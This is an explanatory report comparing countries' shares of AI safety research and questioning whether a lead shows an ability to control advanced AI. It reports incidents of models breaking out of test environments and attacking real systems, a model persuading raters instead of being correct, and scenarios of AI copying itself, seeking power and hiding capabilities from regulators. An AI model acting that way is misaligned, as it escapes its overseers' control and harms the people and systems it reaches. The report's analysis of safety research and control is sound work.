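# National shares of AI safety research and what they show about a country's ability to control advanced AI

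## What does a country's share of AI safety research measure?

AI safety research is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. A country's share of it is the percentage of some total (papers, citations, money or people) that analysts attribute to that country. They can attribute papers to countries because papers list their authors' institutions. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, credits the United States with 21% and China with 12% of the English-language AI safety articles published from 2019 to 2024.

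Some officials, companies and commentators think a lead in published AI safety research suggests that their country could control very capable AI better than its rivals could, perhaps well enough to manage alone. How strongly a lead supports this view depends on what the counted research is about and how much more work it takes to get from a published paper to a system that stays under control.

AI safety is also a small field. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that it made up about 2% of all AI research between 2018 and 2023, or some 45,000 articles. A country can therefore produce a large share of the world's safety research while devoting very little of its own AI research to safety.

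### Alignment, control and frontier models

People worry most about general-purpose AI systems, which can write, program, plan and use other software. The most capable of these at a given time are called frontier models. Developers train a frontier model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot fully predict what else it will do.

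Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple failure. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores throughout training, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which one the agent had learned. In another experiment, people's feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing them it was right, but did not make it right more often. As of February 2026, the report called alignment "an open scientific problem".

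Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and they name three conditions for it. The system must be capable enough to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and someone must have deployed it with enough access to the outside world. Alignment is therefore only part of the problem, because a developer might keep a badly aligned model in check by monitoring it closely and limiting its access, and a person might order an obedient model to undermine everyone else's control. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction. Lawmakers have begun to treat the risk as real enough to regulate. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point to California's Senate Bill 53 and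 the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, both of which address loss of control.

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models and study their risks, though not all use that name. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded in 2024 to coordinate research, testing and guidance, and has since dropped "safety" from its name. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the network, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China.

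Safety research differs from other AI research in its aim. Capability research is meant to make systems more capable, faster or cheaper. ETO counts a paper as safety research if its main subject is getting AI systems to do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use. This includes a study of how a model responds to malicious inputs, but not a new training method that raises accuracy across the board, even though a more accurate system may well be more reliable.

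That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on the field's boundaries, reports no consensus on what makes a topic part of it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with the standard tests that researchers use to score models for safety, since results on many of them rise with general capability. A developer can look safer on such a test just by building a more capable model.

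### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Statisticians who study science have long known that they are measuring proxies. In training slides, the UNESCO Institute for Statistics (2007) said that science and technology cannot be measured directly, and drew research as a black box with people and spending as inputs and publications and patents as outputs. The OECD's *Frascati Manual*, an international guide to research statistics, covers only the inputs.

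Money and people are inputs to research, and papers and citations are outputs. The outcome a government ultimately wants is AI systems that stay under control.

When a town tries to reduce house fires, its inputs are the fire service's budget and staff. Its outputs are the homes it inspects and the smoke alarms it fits, and the outcome is how many houses burn. An accurate count could show that the town had fitted more alarms than any other in the county, and it could still have a whole street burn down, because the alarms had no batteries or because the main problem was old wiring, which alarms can't fix.

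The outcome is much harder to observe with AI than with house fires. Nobody has yet seen a severe loss of control, so the evidence comes from smaller failures. In July 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, disclosed that its model Mythos 5 and an internal research model had broken into real-world systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow, since the models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. When the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them.

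Scoring countries by counting such episodes would be a mistake. The public knows about this one because the developer looked for it and published what it found. A company that does neither would have no such episodes on record, even if they had occurred.

### From a share of papers to control, in four steps

To get from a national research share to the conclusion that a country can control advanced AI alone, one has to accept four claims in turn:

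1. The country has the largest share of the world's AI safety research.
2. That research concerns the control of advanced AI.
3. The lead gives the country's developers a better ability to control their systems than rivals have.
4. That ability is enough for the country to do without its rivals' cooperation.

If any of these fails, the research share is no longer evidence for the conclusion. The conclusion could still be true for another reason, such as a breakthrough that a company kept secret.

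The claim that a country has the largest share of AI safety research is best supported if that country leads whether we count papers or money, all articles or only the most cited, and however we split credit for joint work. ETO credits a paper to every country that has an author on it (full counting), so an article written jointly in Boston and Beijing adds one to both the American and Chinese totals. It assigns authors to countries by institution, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as an American author. It leaves out articles published only in Chinese and all research that has not been made public. The claim would fail if another country led after those gaps were filled or the credit was divided differently.

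ETO's definition of AI safety research covers bias, fairness, explainability and the ways people interact with AI, as well as alignment and the monitoring and control of systems. ETO made the definition broad on purpose and warns that readers with a narrower concern may have a different body of research in mind. The notable research clusters in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. Even an excellent paper on gender bias may not help anyone control a system that is evading shutdown.

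An analyst who wanted to support the claim would have to separate out the research on loss of control and show that the same country leads there too. Bengio and colleagues name several kinds of work that would count, such as interpretability (examining a model's internal workings), using some AI systems to oversee others, and monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The claim would fail if the country's lead in this narrower set were smaller or if another country led. A broad count still provides some weak evidence on this point, because methods for explaining a simple model's decisions can contribute to interpretability.

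A country's alignment capacity is its ability to make its most advanced AI systems behave as intended and to show that they do. A lead in safety research becomes a lead in alignment capacity only if the country's own developers use the research and its rivals cannot use it equally well. The second requirement is a problem because the evidence for the research lead consists of published papers, which rivals can read.

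The claim would have good support if independent testers gave models from several countries the same tests, found that the leading country's models were easier to correct and contain, and traced the difference to research that the other countries lacked. Given what Ren and colleagues found, the tests would need to avoid simply rewarding capability. The claim would fail if rivals' models did just as well, or if developers in the leading country didn't use methods developed there because using them took time.

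The claim that the leading country has **enough safety expertise to do without rivals** depends on whether it can control its own most advanced systems, not on how it compares with other countries. A convincing safety case for each of those systems would strongly support the claim. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The country would also need some protection against failures elsewhere, since a system that escaped control abroad could reach its computers through the internet. The claim would fail if the country's leading developers could not show that their own models will stay under control, or if domestic skill did nothing to prevent a foreign accident.

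### Being ahead and being able

A lead in AI safety research is, at best, evidence that a country has more capacity to align AI than its closest rival. To manage alone, the country needs enough capacity to align the most advanced systems, and comparing it with a rival gives no information about how much is enough. More capable models are presumably harder to control, so a country could extend its lead every year while falling further short of what it needs. Nobody knows how much capacity is required. Bengio and colleagues report that it remains difficult even to say when a model becomes likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be compulsory.

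A lead in safety research is still valuable, because control is a matter of degree. If better research cut the chance of a disaster from, say, 20% to 10%, that would be a very good use of money. But the remaining 10% would be a good reason to accept help.

In public health, governments could compare a ranking with what happened next. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The average was 40.2 out of 100, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) gave the main finding that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5. A few months into the Covid-19 pandemic, NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* explained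 that first place had never meant "adequately prepared". The index had ranked the country 175th for access to healthcare. NTI added that capacity is not enough if a country does not fully use it, and that no country can rely on its own preparedness alone.

Later research on the index has produced mixed results. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19 Response Capacities*, reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at deaths. Seven of the 12 linked higher scores to more deaths, three linked them to fewer, and three found no clear link. (One study falls into two groups because its result reversed after 2021.) Record-keeping may explain some of this, since well-prepared countries count their dead more completely. One of the reviewed studies corrected for that and found that better-prepared countries had lower death rates.

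Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided much of the reporting problem by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that earlier trends would predict. Across 59 countries, higher scores on the health index were associated with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when advanced and emerging economies were each compared only within their own group, because much of it reflected general national capacity, including wealth. A country's share of safety research could mislead in the same way, by reflecting the size of its AI industry. The health index at least scored laboratories, hospitals and surveillance systems, which are much more closely tied to deaths in a pandemic than research papers are to control of AI.

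The nearest thing to such an index for AI is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies rather than countries. Seven outside reviewers graded nine developers from the United States, China and Europe on a fixed scale from A to F. The best overall grade was a C+, and the best grade for existential safety, the category closest to loss of control, was a D+. The reviewers judged companies' practices and plans, largely from public documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, so some of the low marks may reflect missing answers as much as neglect. This does not explain the D+ in existential safety for Anthropic, the top-ranked company overall, which did answer the survey. No developer scored higher in that category.

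## Who claims that their country can keep advanced AI under control?

American, Chinese and British officials seldom claim outright that their own country can keep advanced AI under control. American officials say their country is ahead, Chinese officials say AI must stay under human control, and British ministers point to the institute their government set up to study the problem. The strongest claim comes from newspaper reporting on how people in China see the issue.

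### The United States: being ahead

On 14 May 2026, while American and Chinese delegations met in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China in AI. According to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of this lead, and he doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models "and then roll those out to the world".

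Bessent was confident about America's bargaining position, which is different from its ability to control an AI system. The delegations were discussing how to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting powerful models. Anthropic's Mythos had recently exposed serious software flaws, and Bessent was talking about getting banks to fix them when he predicted a "smooth transition". Fixing those flaws would not show whether Mythos does what its developer intends.

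President Trump wrote on social media on 14 September, "We are leading China, and all others." ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly said the country that leads in AI "wins", and that he opposes stronger regulation because it could let China overtake the US.

Some people who worry far more about loss of control also want an American lead, because they think it would give developers time to make their models safer. Developers in a democracy who were ten months ahead of a less careful rival could spend six months testing and fixing a new model and still release it first, which they couldn't do with a two-month lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to this argument in September 2026, when he called for slower AI development on safety grounds and also wanted the United States to hold back China's progress,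 partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales. But he didn't think an American lead would be enough, since he wrote that pacing development globally would require China's cooperation.

Leading developers may not have much time for safety work before others catch up. Britain's AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap in other skills may be wider, but if this one is typical, a developer that paused for half a year could lose its whole lead. A lead gives developers time for safety work, but it doesn't make AI safer if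 they use that time to stay ahead, as Trump seems to want.

The Americans closest to the research are also much less confident than the politicians. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, starts from a warning by Anthropic researchers that increasingly powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. If a lead in safety research were a good reason for confidence, we would expect the people who produced it to be the calmest. They are not a neutral sample, since people who fear an AI disaster are more likely to take up safety research. Still, a government that cites their expertise as a reason not to worry should probably find out whether they share that view.

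### China: human control and state power

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the speech his most in-depth discussion of AI to date. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research group that wants governments to coordinate on the dangers of AI, quotes him calling for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also wanted China and others to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", which suggests that he did not think the existing measures were good enough.

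Xi's speech set a goal and didn't claim that China had reached it. The word "control" is also ambiguous. Chinese policymakers have long called for "controllable" AI. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University discussion of the speech, note that this can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. They found Xi's explicit mention of "loss of control" newer and more interesting, and took it to mean AI systems themselves going wrong.

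China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had raised that possibility two years earlier. In September 2024 it oversaw an AI safety framework whose drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later the regulator released an expanded version, which added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. In May 2026 it issued joint guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Officials would be unlikely to make such plans if they thought the party could not lose control of AI.

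The New York Times described much more confidence in China on 27 September 2026. The Straits Times' version of the article, *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), says Beijing's response to a rogue AI "could be simple": pull the plug, shut down the internet and detain the people responsible. ZN.UA's Ukrainian summary, *Чому Китай скептично ставиться до попереджень про ризик втрати контролю над ШІ*, explains that many people in China find it almost unthinkable that the Communist Party could lose control of a technology, because it has already brought the internet under control, and during the Covid-19 pandemic it locked down cities and tracked hundreds of millions of citizens. The journalist Afra Wang pointed out that the party can cut off a whole city's electricity or walk up to someone and take their phone, and wondered how anyone could persuade it to fear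 something inside a computer.

That is a reporter's picture of a common attitude, not a statement of government policy. It is also hard to tell how common the attitude is. The debate about AI in China is quiet, which Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes to "control, not consent". If people are careful about what they say in public, a lack of public alarm is poor evidence that they feel safe.

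In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, explains why the United States and China talk past each other. Lee says Americans argue about safety against speed, or how fast developers should make models more capable given how well anyone can test and secure them. The main Chinese argument, in her view, is about control against speed, with control meaning the party's command of information, data and social order.

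Lee's best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology. He did not propose slowing AI development. Lee notes that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which blurs the line between a model that escapes its developers and a model that embarrasses the government. She also asks who would hold the human control that Xi calls for.

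### The United Kingdom: an institute and its experts

British claims are about expertise. The AI Security Institute describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 7 September 2026 that it was the first body of its kind in the world. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that October, Narayan (2026) called the institute "a brilliant part of the British state" with over a hundred technical experts. He compared the present with the early nineteenth century, when Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In 1833 the government created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He implied that laws on AI will also need a state that understands what it is regulating.

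The September statement, Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), comes closer to a claim about control. Over the summer, AI agents had broken through technical restrictions and reached real-world systems during testing and development. Narayan said that existing best practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". If he is right, people already know how to contain today's agents.

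But one of the incidents happened at the AI Security Institute. Few organisations can know more about containing AI agents, and its staff had given the agent internet access on purpose. Afterwards the institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and it is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Its experts presumably knew about such precautions beforehand, so even an organisation of a hundred specialists can evidently know how to contain a system and still fail to do it.

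Narayan said in both September and October that no single country can meet these challenges. In the October speech, he gave openly distributed models as a reason, since no country can isolate itself from them. Taylor (2026), an outsider, credits the institute in *The UK's AI Security Institute* with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but questions whether it is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow.

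### Four grounds for confidence

These statements rest on four kinds of ground, and each leaves a different question open.

| Ground | Who relies on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical lead | Bessent, Trump | Whether the leader can control its own best models |
| Safety research and talent | Narayan | Whether developers apply what the experts know |
| Regulation and state control | Xi, Chen | Whether officials would notice a failure in time to stop it |
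| Values | Bessent | Whether a model given good values will act on them |

A country's values are a reason to be confident in its control of advanced AI only if someone has already solved alignment. With poor alignment methods, even a country with admirable values would build models that don't share them.

None of the officials quoted above bases their confidence on their country's share of AI safety research. Narayan comes closest when he cites a hundred experts, but that is the headcount for one institute, and he doesn't compare it with anyone else's. Bessent assumes that Americans know how to make AI safe when he talks of exporting American best practices, but he offers no evidence that they do.

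Paper counts appear in commentary on AI. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and reported on the trip in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. He cites a database of Chinese safety papers to argue that China is closer behind than Americans think. He mostly leaves it to listeners to infer from a large research share that a country can control AI.

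### The case for counting research

A lead in safety research deserves more weight than these speeches give it, partly because doing the research trains skilled people. When a model does something alarming, its developer needs staff who can work out why within days, which is too little time to train them. A community of such researchers takes a long time to build. Labenz thinks almost all of the Western field grew out of small American non-profits, where a few people with an unpopular idea and one wealthy backer could work on it for a decade. China has no such sector, and its safety researchers work mostly in universities. A count of papers is rough evidence that the United States has a community of skilled researchers that its rivals could not quickly build.

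American researchers are also close to the leading developers, and some work for them. They can study faults in models that outsiders have never seen, and may be able to fix them in the next model. Labenz found that OpenAI and Anthropic lead in both capability and safety, as one would expect if this closeness helps. (Anthropic sponsored the episode.) But he adds that without those two companies, most of the reported safety gap between American and Chinese developers would disappear. If so, the American advantage belongs largely to two firms, and other American developers may be hardly better than Chinese ones at controlling what they build.

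Finally, a good reputation among rivals is hard to fake. A government can pay for more papers, and colleagues can agree to cite each other, but getting foreign competitors to build on bad work is much harder. Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where researchers' slides showed the logos of American and British groups, including METR, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute, as prior work and inspiration. Speakers named hubs in Berkeley and London as models for their own. The Chinese scientists had no obvious reason to flatter these groups. This supports counting citations from abroad more than it supports counting papers.

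If we knew only about two countries' safety research, it would be sensible to expect the one with more well-cited researchers to be better at handling a misbehaving model. But we also know other facts about the countries, and the Chinese argument relies on one of those facts.

### The Chinese argument from state control

A defender of China's position could say that paper counts miss regulation and enforcement. Bengio and colleagues' conditions for loss of control include a system's tendency to undermine people and its access to the outside world. Alignment research addresses the tendency, but a state can restrict the access, for example by refusing to let a product launch. Publication databases don't record such refusals.

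Chinese officials have a good deal of practice at controlling AI. The Cyberspace Administration keeps a registry of approved AI services, and a company must pass a provincial review and then a national one. Labenz reports that companies deal with the regulator every week and sometimes every day. For about six months in 2023, the government kept Chinese companies from launching their chatbots while officials wrote the standards. Officials also seem to believe that they could withdraw a model already in use by pressuring cloud companies and removing it from download sites, and Labenz says that material does disappear from the Chinese internet. He finds it plausible that they could track down an unregistered operator by its electricity use.

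Paper counts also miss research that companies don't publish. Lee notes that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly tests its models for severe risks without publishing the results. Labenz's best guess is that Chinese companies and officials both think setting standards is the government's job, so a company might be overstepping if it published its own safety framework. He still considers it a real failure that Chinese companies promised such frameworks at an international summit in Seoul and never published them.

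All this is a good objection to judging China by its papers, but a much weaker reason to think that China can control advanced AI. In 2023 officials held back products that were not yet on sale, from companies that did as they were told. To stop a system that was already running and working against them, they would have to notice it before power cuts or arrests could help, then find the computers it was using and shut them down before it copied itself elsewhere. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute test environment, according to The Straits Times' September report on China's preparations.

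The pandemic is a worrying precedent for the same reason. China held Covid-19 down at home for most of three years, though its controls did enormous economic and social damage. But the virus had reached other countries by the time China imposed its first lockdown, and a huge wave of infections followed when the government gave up its controls in December 2022. A capable AI system might also plan around attempts to contain it, which a virus can't do.

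According to Lee, a Chinese developer usually worries most about breaking content rules, especially on politically sensitive subjects, because that can threaten its business. The officials and scientists who study severe risks from frontier models appear to have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. The government could use the same regulatory system to address loss of control, and its guidelines for agents are a start. Labenz thinks that reading Xi's "loss of control" as a phrase about social control is incomplete rather than wrong. But regulators who are excellent at finding forbidden content may have little practice at detecting models that hide their capabilities.

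Shutting down AI will also become more disruptive. Lee writes that the government wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 under a national plan called "AI+". If it succeeds, shutting down a widely used model could stop factories, hospitals and government offices. Officials would then have good reasons to wait for more evidence, and the delay would help a system that was trying to escape control.

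Labenz thinks Chinese officials' biggest blind spot is what happens outside China. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, and he thinks officials accept this partly because they believe they could recall a dangerous one. That might work inside China, but officials have no power to remove copies from computers elsewhere, and someone could use one to make a biological weapon whose effects reached China too.

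## How far ahead is the leading country in published safety research?

The United States leads, but by less than the usual figures suggest. According to ETO, American institutions had authors on about 1.75 times as many AI safety articles as Chinese institutions from 2019 to 2024. Most of that gap came from the first three years. By 2024 the ratio was probably closer to 1.2 to 1, and China may have overtaken the United States since.

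These figures depend on how ETO decides which articles are about AI safety and which country each one belongs to.

### How ETO finds the articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) starts from a collection called the Merged Academic Corpus, which holds over 280 million scholarly articles, according to ETO's *Documentation*. The articles come from five sources, including OpenAlex, a free database of research, and arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication. The same paper often appears in several sources, so ETO's software compares titles, abstracts, reference lists and other details to find copies and merge them.

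One set of programs then picks out the articles about AI, and another program picks out those about safety. To build the safety classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as AI safety research or not. They then wrote 83 simple rules, most of which look for particular words, places of publication or dates. They used the rules to roughly label a larger set of articles, including 15,000 that the staff had not read, and trained a statistical model on those labels. ETO ran that model on every AI article with an English title or abstract.

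People often disagree about which articles count as safety research. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, their labels matched the first ones 75% of the time. In ETO's test, people had marked 73% of the articles the model flagged as safety research, and the model found 80% of all the articles people had marked. These two kinds of error partly cancel out, so the model flags about 110 articles for every 100 that people would mark. The errors would distort a comparison between countries only if the model made more of them on one country's papers, for example because Chinese authors used different words for the same topics.

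The model may also do worse on the full corpus than it did in the test. ETO's accuracy scores imply that about 30% of the test articles were about safety, compared with 2–3% of AI articles overall. When safety articles are rarer, false positives usually make up a larger share of the articles the model labels as safety research.

ETO's broad definition even takes in research on training users, but in other places it is surprisingly narrow. ETO normally leaves out research agendas and most work on privacy-preserving methods, and it is less likely to include public policy research or articles that mainly reframe a problem. A good deal of early writing on alignment took the form of research agendas. (Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, makes monthly counts of Chinese papers with a narrower definition.)

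### How ETO assigns articles to countries

ETO assigns each article to a country based on the institution named on it, so if a professor moves from Texas to Tokyo, her old papers still count as American and her new ones count as Japanese.

Across the whole corpus, 21% of articles have no author data, and ETO can't match 28% of the distinct organisations to a country. An article without a known country still counts towards the world total, which makes every country's share look smaller than it is. The ten leading countries' shares of AI safety articles add up to only about 57%. With complete information, all countries' shares would add up to more than 100%, because ETO credits a joint paper to every country involved. If a quarter of the articles had no known country, the American share would be 28% of the remainder rather than 21% of the total. The ratio between the American and Chinese totals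 is more reliable than either share, because missing information affects it only if one country's articles lack it more often than the other's.

Crediting joint papers in full also affects the comparison. Take three imaginary papers:

| Paper | Authors' institutions | Full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Carnegie Mellon | US 1 | US 1 |
| B | Stanford, Tsinghua | US 1, China 1 | US 1/2, China 1/2 |
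| C | Berkeley, Peking, Oxford | US 1, China 1, UK 1 | US 1/3, China 1/3, UK 1/3 |
| **Total** | | US 3, China 2, UK 1 | US 1.83, China 0.83, UK 0.33 |

Full counting, which measures how many papers a country contributed to, gives the United States a share of 100% and China 67%, an American lead of 1.5 to 1. Fractional counting, which roughly measures how much of the work a country did, gives the United States 61% and China 28%, a lead of 2.2 to 1.

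Joint American-Chinese papers therefore make the two countries look closer under full counting. The effect on ETO's totals is probably modest. If there were 1,000 such papers, splitting the credit for them would raise the ratio of American to Chinese articles from 1.75 to 1.8. Papers written with other countries could raise or lower the ratio, depending on whether the United States or China collaborates more.

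### The totals for 2019 to 2024

The table combines figures from ETO with rounded national populations for 2024. "Top-cited" articles are the most-cited 10% of those published in the same year.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of top-cited articles | Articles per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% | 35 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% | 5 |
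| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% | 31 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% | 36 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% | 2 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 4% | 36 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 4% | 44 |

Excluding China, the United States published more than the next four countries combined. Per person, it published about as much as Britain and Canada, and much less than Australia. Singapore, with about six million people, had 165 top-cited articles, or roughly 27 per million, compared with fewer than five per million for the United States. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications on artificial intelligence per million people* (2026) makes the same adjustment for AI research in general.

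Articles per person are a good measure of how much effort a country puts in for its size, but the total matters more for questions about control. An American developer with a misbehaving model can use all 11,829 American articles, whatever the country's population, so the per-person figure is a poor measure of what the country could do with the results.

The research is also less concentrated in American institutions than one might expect from the national totals. Carnegie Mellon University published the most articles (646), but Tsinghua University came second with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences third with 494, ahead of MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. The United States leads because it has many strong institutions, including Google and Microsoft, both in the top ten. Britain ranks fourth among countries but has no institution in the top ten.

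Among companies, Google leads with 363 articles, followed by Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and the Chinese company Tencent. Bosch, the German engineering firm, is eighth with 93. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that Labenz thought were furthest ahead in safety, are not in the top ten, so each must have had fewer than the 76 articles that put Baidu in tenth place.

Part of the reason is that ETO counts articles in journals, preprint servers and similar outlets, so it would miss a study a company published only on its own website. Companies also keep a lot of their work private. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, an article on ETO's first safety figures, noted that large technology companies had been publishing less since ChatGPT made AI commercially important. ETO's count, which ranks Bosch above Anthropic, is an adequate measure of academic publishing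 but a poor guide to who knows how to handle a frontier model.

### What the six-year total hides

China's output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024 and America's by 66%, so the two countries' totals for the whole period don't show how they compared at the end of it. We can estimate that from ETO's figures if we assume that each country's output grew at its own constant annual rate.

Growth of 66% over five years is about 11% a year, and growth of 365% is about 36% a year. If a country published *a* articles in 2019 and its output was multiplied by *g* every year, its six-year total is

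*a* × (1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + *g*⁴ + *g*⁵).

For the United States, *g* is about 1.107 and the sum in brackets comes to 7.85. Dividing 11,829 by 7.85 gives about 1,510 articles in 2019. For China, *g* is about 1.36, the sum is 14.8, and the 2019 figure is about 460. The other years follow:

| Year | United States (estimate) | China (estimate) | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,510 | 460 | 3.3 to 1 |
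| 2020 | 1,670 | 620 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2021 | 1,850 | 850 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 2022 | 2,040 | 1,150 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 2023 | 2,260 | 1,570 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 2024 | 2,500 | 2,130 | 1.2 to 1 |

One more year at the same rates would put China slightly ahead in 2025.

These are estimates that assume smooth growth, not ETO's yearly counts, and real growth is uneven. But over the whole period China's output grew by a factor of 4.65 and America's by a factor of 1.66, so the ratio of American to Chinese output fell by a factor of 2.8, however growth varied from year to year.

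The size of the American lead in 2024 is uncertain because it depends on when research in the two countries grew. If all the growth in both countries had come in 2020, the American lead in 2024 would have been 1.6 to 1. If it had all come in 2024, China would have been about 10% ahead that year. ETO reported an especially big jump in safety research worldwide in 2023, which suggests that the growth came late and that the estimate of 1.2 to 1 may slightly overstate the American lead.

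Anyone could replace these estimates with a proper count. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes its AI safety label for the works in OpenAlex that its models have classified, according to its *Documentation* for another of its datasets. A researcher could use those labels to count articles by year and divide the credit for joint papers. The latest figures would still need care, because ETO says that data for the most recent two years may be seriously incomplete.

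India's output has grown faster still, from about 65 articles in 2019 to 1,000 in 2024 by the same calculation. That would put it well ahead of Germany and Britain in 2024. But its articles average 13 citations each, compared with 48 for American ones.

### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

ETO has released figures for AI safety three times, and the American share has dropped steeply each time:

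| Release | Years covered | Articles worldwide | US share | China share | US share of top-cited | China share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2025 | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2026 | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

(The last worldwide total is an estimate from the national counts and shares.)

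The drop in ETO's count of American safety articles does not reflect a collapse in American safety research. According to ETO, the United States had 30% of about 45,000 articles in the 2025 release, or roughly 13,500, and 11,829 in the 2026 release. The 2026 release moved the six-year window forward by a year, dropping 2018 and adding 2024. Since American output was growing, the total should have risen. It fell by about 1,700, so something about the counting must have changed.

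In the autumn of 2025, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) replaced most of its data matching authors to institutions with the output of its own system. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* says this added more than 3.5 million links between articles and countries, but lowered some publication counts because the new system corrected mistakes. ETO also removed Web of Science, a commercial database, at the same time, and lost about 7% of its publications as a result. It found that this loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so the new matching system is the more likely reason for the American drop.

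As a rough guess, three or four points of the nine-point fall in the American share were real, and the other five or six came from the change in method. On the smooth-growth estimate, the new method would have yielded about 10,700 American articles for 2018 to 2023, rather than 13,500. If it had yielded between 42,000 and 45,000 articles worldwide for those years, the American share would have been 24% or 25%.

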